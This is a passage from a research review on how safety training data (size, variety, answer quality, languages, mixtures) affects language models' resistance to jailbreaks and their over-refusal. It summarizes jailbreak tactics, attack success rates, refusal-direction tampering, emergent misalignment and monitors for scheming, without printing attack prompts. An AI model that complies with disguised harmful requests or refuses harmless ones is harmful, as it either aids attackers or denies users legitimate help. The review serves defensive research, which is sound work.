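Longer reasoning was not necessarily better. For the 7B model, training on brief reasoning by GPT-4o led to 7.3% attack success, and training on reasoning that went through a fixed checklist of harms led to 4.0%, compared with 6.7% for the longer instructed answers. Both shorter forms caused more over-refusal, at 12.0% and 10.7%. Training on one stock refusal with no reasoning left attack success at 63.3%, the same as before safety training. The stock refusal worked well against attacks on another model, Qwen3-14B, but that model's score on a programming test fell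 from 63.9% to 25.9%.

The number of examples also mattered, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples and concluded that 1,000 were enough for strong safety on their tests. Kim and Kim, who had compared forms of refusal with 256 safety examples, repeated the comparison with 512, 1,024 and 2,048. At every size, training on answers that gave only the reason for declining caused fewer false refusals than training on answers that included a refusal statement.

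### A few hundred examples from a large pool

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, chose 700 out of about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples. To choose them, they trained a small classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity at each token, how likely it was to refuse. In many reasoning models, the estimate stayed high during the reasoning about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers kept the examples with the largest drops, where the model seemed to recognize the harm but was about to comply anyway.

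| Training data | Direct requests, 8B | Direct requests, 7B | WildJailbreak test, 8B | WildJailbreak test, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety set | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The table shows attack success rates. Training on 700 examples, less than 2% of the data, achieved between 76% and 93% of the full set's reduction in attack success. Yin and colleagues call the safety of these models comparable to that of models trained on the full set, but the smaller set left attack success rates two to six times as high. On the WildJailbreak test, the 7B model trained on 700 examples gave harmful answers to 6% of prompts, compared with 1% for the one trained on the full set. That difference could matter a great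 deal for a product with millions of users.

The main comparison has no random sample of 700, so it can't show how much the selection helped. It also doesn't measure over-refusal, which could differ between the sets. The models trained on 700 examples did score slightly better than those trained on the full set on two general tests of knowledge and reasoning, in all four comparisons.

Random samples can work well for a related task, training guard models, which classify prompts and answers as harmful or harmless but do not answer users. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models to write out reasoning before each verdict. They mainly measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful cases or flags harmless ones.

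Models trained on 500 random examples averaged 0.746. The average rose to 0.780 with 1,000 examples, 0.828 with 2,500 and 0.840 with 5,000, nearly the same as the 0.841 for the full dataset. In another run, Sreedhar and colleagues trained on one sample of 500 examples for 50 passes instead of the usual five, and the score reached 0.828.

That run used as many training steps as five passes through 5,000 examples, so most of the small sample's disadvantage seems to have come from too little training rather than too few examples. Other studies that give every dataset the same number of passes may therefore underestimate small sets. The same base model already scored 0.774 without any of this training, which makes the result less dramatic than it sounds.

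The 500-example run shows that a guard model can do without most of the repetition in the full dataset. Sreedhar and colleagues treat the run as a test of whether a guard model needs diverse data, but a random sample of 500 still contains most of the dataset's common topics. The run did not test how a guard model would do with 500 examples about a single kind of harm.

### Varying the topics, wording and attack types

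In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested what breadth contributes by reducing three kinds of variety. To build the data, they first had a model with no safety training invent scenarios in 14 areas of harm and characters who might take part in them. The model then wrote harmful requests in the voice of each character, and GPT-4o-mini wrote answers that identify the harm and offer constructive guidance. The resulting dataset, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. For TRIDENT-Edge, which has 18,773 examples, the researchers disguised the requests with six attack methods.

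To reduce variety in wording, they had a model rewrite the requests in simpler vocabulary without changing their intent. They made a second low-variety set by choosing requests that resembled one another. Each set had 3,000 examples. After training on either low-variety set, Llama-3.1-8B had an average attack success rate of about 19% over seven tests, compared with 12% after training on the more varied wording and 27% without safety training. The rewritten set is the better test of wording, because requests that resemble one another probably also share topics.

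Another experiment compared training examples from only two areas of harm with examples from all 14, using requests of similar length in both sets. The model trained on two areas did somewhat better in those areas than the model trained on all 14, and worse in the others. Both were safer than the original model, so refusal training on a few topics partly carried over to the rest. All the test requests came from TRIDENT-Core and shared a style with the training data, so a model trained on two topics might do worse on requests from another source.

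The comparison of attack types used the same underlying requests in every set. One set disguised every request with the same method, a second used a different method throughout, and the matching examples from TRIDENT-Edge used a mixture of methods.

| Test | No safety training | First method only | Second method only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that only the mixture contained | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
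| Attack from the first single-method set | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Collection of other jailbreaks, DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Collection of other jailbreaks, JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Training on the mixture gave the lowest rate on all four tests. Its advantage over the better single method was 27 points when the test used an attack from the mixture, but only five or six points on the two outside collections. Covering an attack in training clearly helps, but variety helped much less against unanticipated attacks in this experiment.

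The difficulty of the examples could explain some of the difference. Wu and colleagues included a disguised request in TRIDENT-Edge only if it got past the defenses of Llama-3.1-8B, the model they later trained. They describe no such check for the single-method sets, so the mixture may have been harder for this model as well as more varied.

The TRIDENT paper also compares TRIDENT-Edge with earlier collections, using 3,000 examples from each. For four of those collections, new answers were generated in the same way as for TRIDENT, so the main difference was the prompts. On five outside tests, the average attack success rate was 6% after training on TRIDENT-Edge, 9% on WildJailbreak, 10% on the synthetic set AART, and 16% on messages from real ChatGPT users.

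AART led to better results than the real messages, even though it is among the least varied of these sets in both wording and topic and the real messages are among the most varied. Measured variety is therefore a poor guide to a prompt set's value when the sets also differ in other ways. For example, real messages may be vague or only mildly harmful.

### WildJailbreak's four kinds of prompt

WildJailbreak, the source of the prompts in SafeChain, was an early attempt to cover attacks on a large scale. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which describes the dataset, found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in about 17,000 prompts from two large collections of real chatbot conversations, and grouped them into 5,688 kinds. Existing safety training sets had about two tactics per prompt, compared with about six in the real jailbreaks. A language model then combined the tactics to disguise other harmful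 requests.

The dataset has 262,000 prompts with answers, in four groups:

- direct harmful requests
- harmless requests that resemble them
- harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks
- harmless requests in the same elaborate style as the jailbreaks

The harmless groups are there to prevent over-refusal. A model trained only on the disguised harmful requests might learn to refuse any prompt with a long story or an unusual role.

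In experiments that left out parts of the data, all four groups contributed to a good balance between safety and over-refusal. Training on either direct requests or jailbreaks made a model safer against the other, but training on both made it the most robust. Safety kept improving gradually as more of the dataset was added, without a loss of general ability. This seems to conflict with the later success of small sets, but the amount of data a model needs probably depends on how varied the attacks are and how capable the model already is.

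Two other studies give mixed evidence on breadth. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compares ways of choosing safety examples that keep a model safe while it learns from other data. With 150 examples, sampling across categories of harm reduced a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.32, compared with 1.48 for random sampling. The gap between the two methods shrank to 0.07 with 250 examples and 0.04 with 1,000, presumably because a larger random sample covers most categories. On a separate benchmark, the attack success rate was 23.4% for category sampling and 27.4% for random sampling, with uncertainty ranges that overlapped slightly.

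*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding more kinds of misbehavior to guard models' training data consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. For several other kinds of misbehavior missing from the training data, the additions made no difference or made detection worse.

### What random samples say about curation

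A small set may perform well because it was carefully selected, or because the large set contained a lot of repetition. Testing a random sample of the same size can help distinguish these explanations. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* compares random samples of 2,400 examples with the complete datasets on two models. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers over six tests and the average rate of over-refusal over five.

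| Model and dataset | Harmful answers, sample | Harmful answers, full set | Over-refusal, sample | Over-refusal, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3% | 2.0% | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Core | 3.1% | 2.5% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1, WildJailbreak | 17.7% | 10.8% | 36.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TRIDENT-Edge | 5.1% | 2.8% | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TRIDENT-Core | 4.2% | 3.9% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
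| Qwen3.5-9B, WildJailbreak | 10.2% | 10.1% | 33.2% | 28.5% |

Randomly discarding roughly nine-tenths of the examples from the two TRIDENT datasets raised the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 2.3 points. Since the remaining examples were not chosen for quality, small sets may succeed in good part because large sets are so repetitive that almost any reasonable sample would work.

This agrees with the theory for expert data. A random sample keeps each kind of request and answer in roughly the same proportion as the full set, so the concentrability coefficient hardly changes unless rare kinds of request drop out of the sample.

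WildJailbreak is the exception on Llama, where training on the sample led to a much higher rate of harmful answers than training on the full set. The gap was widest on one set of jailbreaks, where the rate was 33% for the sample and 15% for the full set. WildJailbreak contains thousands of kinds of tactic, so a sample of 2,400 must miss or barely represent many of them. But on Qwen the average rate of harmful answers was almost the same for both, which suggests that some models need fewer examples of each tactic. Each figure comes from one random sample, so small differences may be chance.

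The TRIDENT results also need qualifying because Llama refused about half of the harmless prompts after training on either the sample or the full set. Wu and colleagues used attack success to judge the separate effects of wording and attack types, so part of each reduction could come from the model becoming more likely to refuse anything suspicious.

The same study also tries selecting examples for coverage. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret, such as one for biological weapons. The method adds prompts one at a time, giving priority to those that activate the most new safety-related features per word. Without the adjustment for length, it tended to select long prompts, and the resulting model did better against jailbreaks but worse on plain harmful requests.

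Llama trained on the final set of 2,400 examples, called LIS, gave 4.4% harmful answers and had a 27.7% over-refusal rate, a much better balance than with the random TRIDENT samples. But half of the LIS examples are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the TRIDENT sets have none, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing prompts for coverage.

### Breadth and quality at a fixed size

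Most of these small sets were both carefully selected and broad. Wang and colleagues filtered a pool from 18 sources and then balanced it. LIS selects safety prompts to cover as many features as possible. The 500 examples for guard models were a random sample from a broad dataset, and the 700 examples from WildJailbreak came from a pool with thousands of jailbreak tactics. These results show that a developer can discard many repetitive examples with little loss, but not that collecting 1,000 excellent examples on only a few topics would work as well.

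To separate the effects of breadth and answer quality, researchers would need four training sets of the same size. Two would cover many topics and framings, and two would cover only a few. Within each pair, the prompts would be identical, but one set would have carefully written answers and the other template refusals. Testing models trained on each set with familiar and unfamiliar requests, both harmful and harmless, would show how much breadth and quality each improve the results and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

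None of the experiments described here varies both the quality of the answers and the range of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared better and worse answers to 200 questions disguised in many ways, but did not repeat the comparison with a wider range of questions. Wu and colleagues varied the range of prompts but used only one method of writing answers. Combining their figures wouldn't fill the gap, because the two studies used different tests, models and definitions of a successful attack.

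The missing comparison matters because coverage and quality might interact. A careful answer explains what is wrong with a request, and a model might apply that explanation to topics missing from the training data, so better answers would reduce the need for more prompts. But if a model learns to refuse mainly from a prompt's surface features, excellent answers to a narrow set of prompts would still leave it vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Template refusals might also do more damage in a broad set than in a narrow one, because the model would learn to give them in more situations.

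## Whether refusals carry over to requests unlike the training data

In 2023 and 2024, researchers repeatedly found that a model could refuse a direct harmful request and then comply with a reworded version. Most refusal training had used direct requests, so models may have learned what harmful requests usually look like without learning what makes them harmful. In that case, a developer would have to collect every new style of rewording as it appeared. But better answers to the existing requests might also help if they taught the model what the different versions have in common.

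Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, compared the effect of adding requests with the effect of improving answers. (This is a different group from the one behind STAR-1.) They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without refusal training, on either a small dataset of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests or a large one of 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary requests. GPT-4o wrote the answers. In the standard version, each harmful request got a direct refusal.

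The other version used a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. GPT-4o received each harmful request with written guidelines to reason step by step, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its steps from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the lowest score. Other models filtered out any example that didn't follow the guidelines or failed to refuse. The researchers then removed the guidelines from the prompts, so the trained model had to learn to reason this way without them.

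The models were tested on direct requests and on four families of attack that were not in the training data. The table gives attack success rates, with the four families labeled A to D.

| Test | Direct refusals, 800 | Direct refusals, 5,000 | Reasoning, 800 | Reasoning, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Family A | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Family B | 50% | 58% | 0.5% | 0% |
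| Family C | 66% | 50% | 19% | 17% |
| Family D | 84% | 92% | 72% | 44% |

Eight hundred examples with reasoning gave better results than 5,000 direct refusals on every test. Adding more direct refusals made the model worse against three of the four unfamiliar families, and the four-family average rose from 58% to 61%. The added requests were also phrased directly, so this doesn't show the effect of more varied phrasing. Harmful requests also made up a smaller share of the large dataset (14%, compared with 24%), which may have weakened the refusals. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the larger set of direct refusals did help a little, lowering the average from 77% to 69%.

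Reasoning alone explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers left out the reflection and scoring, family A attacks succeeded 30% of the time, almost as often as against the model trained on direct refusals (31.5%), although the success rate for family B fell from 50% to 2.5%. Adding reflection and scores lowered the family A rate to 11%, and requiring the answer to follow the lowest score lowered it to 4.5%. The model therefore needed an explicit link between identifying a problem and refusing. In one example, the reasoning-only model wrote that a request was concerning and then complied anyway, much like the weak vacillation that Zhang and colleagues found in their training data.

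A fifth family of attacks still succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning model and 58% against the 70B one. The researchers wrote a guideline based on the successful attempts and placed it before each test prompt, which lowered the rates to 14% and 4%. The same guideline barely helped the models trained on direct refusals, against which the attacks still succeeded 96% and 84% of the time. This suggests that a reasoning model can use a new instruction, but the researchers had already seen the attack when they wrote the guideline.

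Two other methods, which train a model's internal activity directly, worked better than the reasoning method against family D. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, the reasoning method lowered the attack success rate from 32% to 26%. The models trained with the other two methods had rates of 4% and 2%. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they don't measure how often any of these models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

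### One safe answer in 128

A model that complies with a reworded request might lack the knowledge to recognize it, or might have the knowledge and fail to use it. To find out which, Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt from the models trained on direct refusals. Under this Best-of-N sampling, an attack counted as successful only if none of the answers was safe. With 128 samples, attack success on the unfamiliar families was on average 60% lower than with the single most likely answer. The researchers concluded that the models had enough safety knowledge, but that direct refusals did not bring it out consistently.

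That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Suppose a model gives a safe answer to a reworded request only 2% of the time. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one safe answer in 128 is

$$1-0.98^{128}\approx 0.92.$$

The attack would succeed on 98% of real attempts, but this measure would put its success rate at only 8%. One safe answer shows that the model can answer safely, but it is weak evidence that the model will do so when a user asks once.

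An answer can be safe without being a refusal. Random sampling sometimes produces a confused or irrelevant answer, which a safety classifier may well label safe. Running the same test on the base model before refusal training would show how many of the safe answers came from chance or from pretraining.

The results for smaller samples are another reason for caution, because they show that the chance of getting a safe answer varies greatly between prompts. For the 8B model trained on 5,000 direct refusals, family D succeeded 92% of the time with one answer, 64% with the best of eight, and 32% with the best of 64. If the chance were the same for every prompt, the rate at 64 samples would have been about 3%. For about a third of the prompts, none of the 64 answers was safe, so even this lenient test found no hidden ability to refuse them.

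The finding is more useful as a guide to further training. Under the coverage principle, later reinforcement learning works only if the model already produces some good answers, and this model did for most of these prompts.

### Distance between training and test requests

To explain why direct refusals fail to carry over, Wang, Qin and colleagues use a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another. In informal terms,

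$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, in this case the attack success rate. The distance $d$ measures how differently the model represents the training requests and the test requests. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error that would remain even with the best available rule for both kinds of request.

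With 5,000 direct refusals, the error on familiar requests was 3.5%, so more examples of the same kind could lower the bound by at most 3.5 percentage points. But the error on family D was 92%, so if the bound holds, the distance and $\lambda$ must add up to at least 88.5%, and nearly all the room for improvement is in those two terms.

A developer can reduce the distance by extending prompt coverage to include prompts that resemble the attacks, or by changing the answers so that the model learns to represent a reworded request much as it represents the direct one. The researchers' plots of internal activity suggest that the reasoning data had the second effect. The unfamiliar attacks overlapped with helpful requests after training on direct refusals, but almost all of them were clearly separate after training on reasoning.

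The plots are suggestive, but the researchers did not calculate the distance or $\lambda$. The bound is an upper limit, so a large distance allows a high error rate but does not guarantee one. $\lambda$ can also change with the representation. If a model represented every request identically, the distance would be zero, but no rule could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Measuring only attack success would not reveal that failure.

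### The shared refusal signal

As a model reads a prompt, its internal activity can be written as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding that a single direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses. If very different harms all shift the activity along this direction, refusal training on some topics should partly carry over to others. That could explain why training on two areas of harm in the TRIDENT experiments gave some protection in the other twelve.

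The shared signal does not capture everything. Park, Jeong and colleagues wrote matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in 11 categories. For each category, they separated the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt into a part common to all harms and a part specific to that category. They then added the specific part to a model's activity while it read harmless instructions, to test whether the model would treat them as harmful.

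The specific signals for hate and for adult content often made the models classify a harmless instruction as harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the remaining five had little effect. The ranking of categories was almost identical across three models, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The models differed more in which signals led to refusals, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80.

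Judging a request harmful and refusing it were also partly separate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate signal raised the share of harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. The illegal-activity signal raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. A model that has learned to recognize a new kind of harm may therefore still fail to refuse requests that involve it. Because the experiment altered the models' activity and not their training data, it can't show how many categories a dataset needs.

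Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that a signal shared by two kinds of refusal can carry over unequally between them. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as a question about an invented person. The internal directions for the two had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from internal activity was right 80–86% of the time on the unanswerable questions. A classifier trained on the unanswerable questions was right only 58–63% of the time on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. Training on one kind of refusal therefore may not help with another, even when their internal signals are very similar.

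### Varied prompts with near-identical answers

A dataset can have thousands of different prompts but very little variety in its answers. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this "mismatch between prompt diversity and completion homogeneity" in three safety datasets. In WildJailbreak's answers, only 4.8% of two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. The entropy of single tokens was 9.2 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 580 tokens, compared with 12.1 bits, or about 4,200 tokens, in the general data.

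If many harmful prompts have the same answer, the model can reach a low SFT loss by detecting any feature that those prompts share and ordinary ones lack, such as alarming vocabulary or an elaborate style. Once it has found such a feature, more prompts with that feature teach it little. An answer that explains what is wrong with each request is harder to produce from that feature alone, because the model has to use the details of the request.

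Liu and colleagues offer limited evidence for this account. When they raised the share of safety examples in a 1-billion-parameter model's training data from 0% to 40%, the rate of false refusals rose from 63% to 84%. But a larger share of safety data adds both refusals and repetition, and they did not compare varied refusals with repetitive ones. A false-refusal rate of 63% without any safety data is also strangely high. They attribute the problem to internal activity becoming concentrated in a few directions. They describe their remedy as a penalty on that concentration, but their formula rewards it. Because they measured harm by false refusals, the study can't show whether repetitive answers cause a model to miss unfamiliar attacks.

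Kim and Kim have more direct evidence on attacks because they varied only the answers. They tested the models on four benchmarks of harder harmful requests, including jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B had an average attack success rate of 25% after training on stock refusals alone and 20% after training on reasons alone. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 27% and 15%. Training on answers with both a stock refusal and reasons led to almost the same rates as training on reasons alone. So the models trained on stock refusals alone were more vulnerable to these attacks because their training answers lacked reasons, not because of the stock phrase itself.

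Varying the wording of the refusal may help with a different threat. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, shows that the spread of the first-token training targets depends on how common the most frequent opening is. If that opening begins a share $f$ of the refusals, the spread is

$$\frac{1}{f}.$$

The spread of refusal openings is 1 when every refusal starts with the same token and 5 when five openings are equally common. In a 1-billion-parameter model, more varied openings tended to distribute the internal refusal signal over more directions, which made refusals harder to switch off by tampering with the model's internals. Most attackers can only change the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that varied openings would help against them.

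### The same refusal across rewordings

In consistency training, a developer uses a model's existing refusal of a direct request to train the model on reworded versions of that request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tried this with only 100 harmful prompts, each paired with rewordings, in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*.

Their method uses two copies of the model. The student reads the reworded request and writes an answer. The teacher, a frozen copy, reads the direct request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. For a reworded prompt $\tilde x$ and a direct one $x$, the training signal for token $y_t$ is

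$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose the student begins to comply with a token to which it gives a probability of 90%, while the teacher gives it 1%. The difference is $\ln 90$, or about 4.5, and training makes that token less likely. If the student gives the first token of a refusal 5% and the teacher gives it 95%, the difference is about −2.9, and training makes the token more likely.

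The average of this over the student's answers is a KL divergence, as in preference training. But here the reference model is given a version of the prompt that it refuses, so the penalty favors refusal.

In a supervised version tested for comparison, the teacher answers the direct requests in advance, and the student learns to copy those answers when it sees the rewordings. Before this training, attacks using 100 other harmful prompts, reworded in a similar way, succeeded against three models 32%, 38% and 36% of the time. Afterward, the rates were 0%, 0% and 1% with the on-policy method, and 0%, 4% and 0% with the supervised one.

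The difference was larger against an attacking model that the researchers trained separately against each defended model. It succeeded about 97% of the time against the untrained models, 12% and 4% of the time against the supervised versions of two Qwen models, and almost never against the models with on-policy training. The paper gives inconsistent averages for the supervised method. The attack success rate is 5% in the results section and an implied 13% in the abstract, but the introduction reports that the attacker broke 87% of the test behaviors. The size of on-policy training's advantage over the supervised method is therefore uncertain.

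The third model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted the attacker about equally well with either method, but the supervised version refused many more harmless requests, and its scores on three general tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics fell below 10%. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability. Training on the student's own current answers probably explains the difference. Prompt coverage and a better set of written refusals do not, because both versions started from the same 100 prompts.

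These results show that training on very few topics can teach a model to ignore rewording. They don't show that it can learn to refuse new kinds of harm, because the teacher must already refuse the direct request. The training and test prompts also came from one benchmark, HarmBench. A developer might need many more than 100 prompts to cover the direct requests that its model fails to refuse.

### How the effects of narrow training fade

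Research on harmful training offers another way to study how far a narrow dataset's influence reaches. Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behavior, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect weakens as questions get further from the training data. (They are not the group that studied the survival instinct.)

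Before the harmful training began, the researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts. They did this by comparing the original model's internal activity on each test prompt with its average activity on the training prompts. After training, another model scored how harmful each answer was. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so the prompts closest to the training prompts usually got the most harmful answers. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and used the layer of the model with the strongest correlation.

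The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the meaning, the share of misaligned answers to general questions fell by 52.5% on average.

If refusals likewise become less reliable as requests differ more from the training examples, a developer would do better to spread 1,000 examples across many kinds of request than to cluster them around a few. Refusals learned in chat might also be weaker when a model works as an agent, where a harmful request may arrive as a file or a sequence of actions.

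The findings of Li, Dai and colleagues may not apply to refusal training, because they trained only on harmful data, in models that already had safety training. Refusal training may carry further than harmful training because it can build on an existing refusal signal, or less far because attackers look for gaps. Distance was also a poor guide to harmfulness when the researchers paraphrased questions or added random tokens, with correlations between the two ranging from −0.23 to 0.07. Jailbreaks often change the form of a request but keep its purpose, so distance might not help developers predict whether a model will refuse them.

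The measure is also weak for broad datasets because it uses the average of all the training prompts, and the average of a set about weapons, medicine and fraud may not be close to any of the three. To find gaps in such a set, a developer would have to measure the distance from a request to the nearest training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues did not test this.

### New harm categories

Holding out a whole category of harm is difficult because categories overlap. A request for help with a phishing email could count as fraud, cybercrime or a privacy violation, so deleting the examples labeled "fraud" may leave many similar ones behind. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for a study of how models produce harmful answers. A model gives each example as many labels as apply, and the researchers drop every example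 whose labels include the test category, then check the rest by hand. Refusal-training experiments could use the same procedure.

Han and colleagues trained models to give safety warnings, then tested them on questions from different safety domains. The warnings relied on facts such as the choking risk that whole cherry tomatoes pose to children under two. In that example, the teacher model received the fact and an instruction to mention it, while the student received only a parent's request for a recipe. The on-policy method did better than supervised training on two of three models and about the same on the third, so some of what the models learned carried over to new domains. But on harmless questions about the same domains, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after training because it refused some of them.

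### New languages

It is easier to test whether refusals carry over between languages than between harm categories, because researchers can keep the topics and the style of the answers the same. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) generated harmful requests in 12 European languages from the same 14 harm categories and 10 styles. They paired each request with a refusal and a harmful answer, then used DPO to train two Llama models whose refusals had been removed. The table gives attack success in six languages with less training text: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

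| Training languages | Examples | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on English alone provided most of the protection in other languages, but the 70B model's remaining failures were unevenly spread. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in Polish, 14% in Slovak and 20% in Slovenian. Adding the other high-resource languages made the dataset six times as large and lowered the average attack success rate from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding the six test languages then doubled the dataset and lowered the average to 0.8%, so which languages were included probably mattered more than the number of examples.

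The 8B model gave the opposite result, doing better with English data alone than with all 12 languages. Even in Latvian, attacks succeeded slightly less often after training on English (6%) than after training on Latvian (8%). Training only on Latvian left attacks in English succeeding 35% of the time. Examples may teach a model more in a language it knows well. However, training only on English made the model much less likely to reply in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

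These models may have had an easier task than a model learning to refuse for the first time. Their original safety training covered several languages, and removing their refusals may have left much of that learning intact. The English examples might have restored an ability that already worked across languages.

Results are worse for languages with even less training text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse about 5% of harmful prompts in English, 24% in Belarusian, and most in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. The model's internal activity also separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in those four languages than in English. These rates overstate the harm because they count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even if the model misunderstood the question. In Belarusian, for instance, only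 16% of answers counted as successful attacks.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the English refusal signal appears when three models process harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and about 27% in the other, Llama with Swahili. They measured internal activity, not answers, so a weak signal doesn't establish that the models would comply. But the result suggests that a shared refusal signal helps only if a request activates it, and training on English examples may not make that happen in a language the model handles poorly.

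A single benchmark can miss such gaps. According to *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training on high-resource languages alone left Qwen3-8B with an attack success rate of 5.9% on one multilingual benchmark and 23.4% on another. Adding text in the other languages made the transfer more stable. A developer who ran only the first benchmark might have decided not to add them.

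## How the mixture of harmful, harmless and general data changes refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, because the wording and style that reveal a disguised attack also occur in fiction, medical questions and advice on killing weeds. Developers try to limit this by adjusting the mixture of training data, which can include harmful requests with safe answers, harmless requests that look harmful with helpful answers, and general data such as ordinary instructions.

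In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions, either alone or with 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture. Scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed with any number of safety examples.

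With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mixture, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. The rest of the mixture was general instructions, so a large amount of ordinary harmless data did not teach the model to distinguish safe prompts like these from harmful ones.

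The form of the harmful prompts also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote questions from red-team data as instructions and trained separate models on each version. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. A mixture of half questions and half instructions worked about as well as instructions alone.

### Why refusals spread to look-alikes

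In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated this recipe on three newer models, using 20,000 general examples and 1,000 refusals. After training, the two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of benign prompts that resembled harmful ones. Refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts rose together during training. Partway through, one model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

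The explanation starts with what one training step does. When a model learns to give a refusal $r$ to a harmful prompt $x$, the probability of the same refusal to another prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(r\mid x')\approx\eta\,\nabla\log\pi(r\mid x')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(r\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that refusal more likely. If the two directions are similar, learning to refuse one prompt means learning to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues estimated this similarity for the first token of the answer, using 25 prompts of each kind. It was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it.

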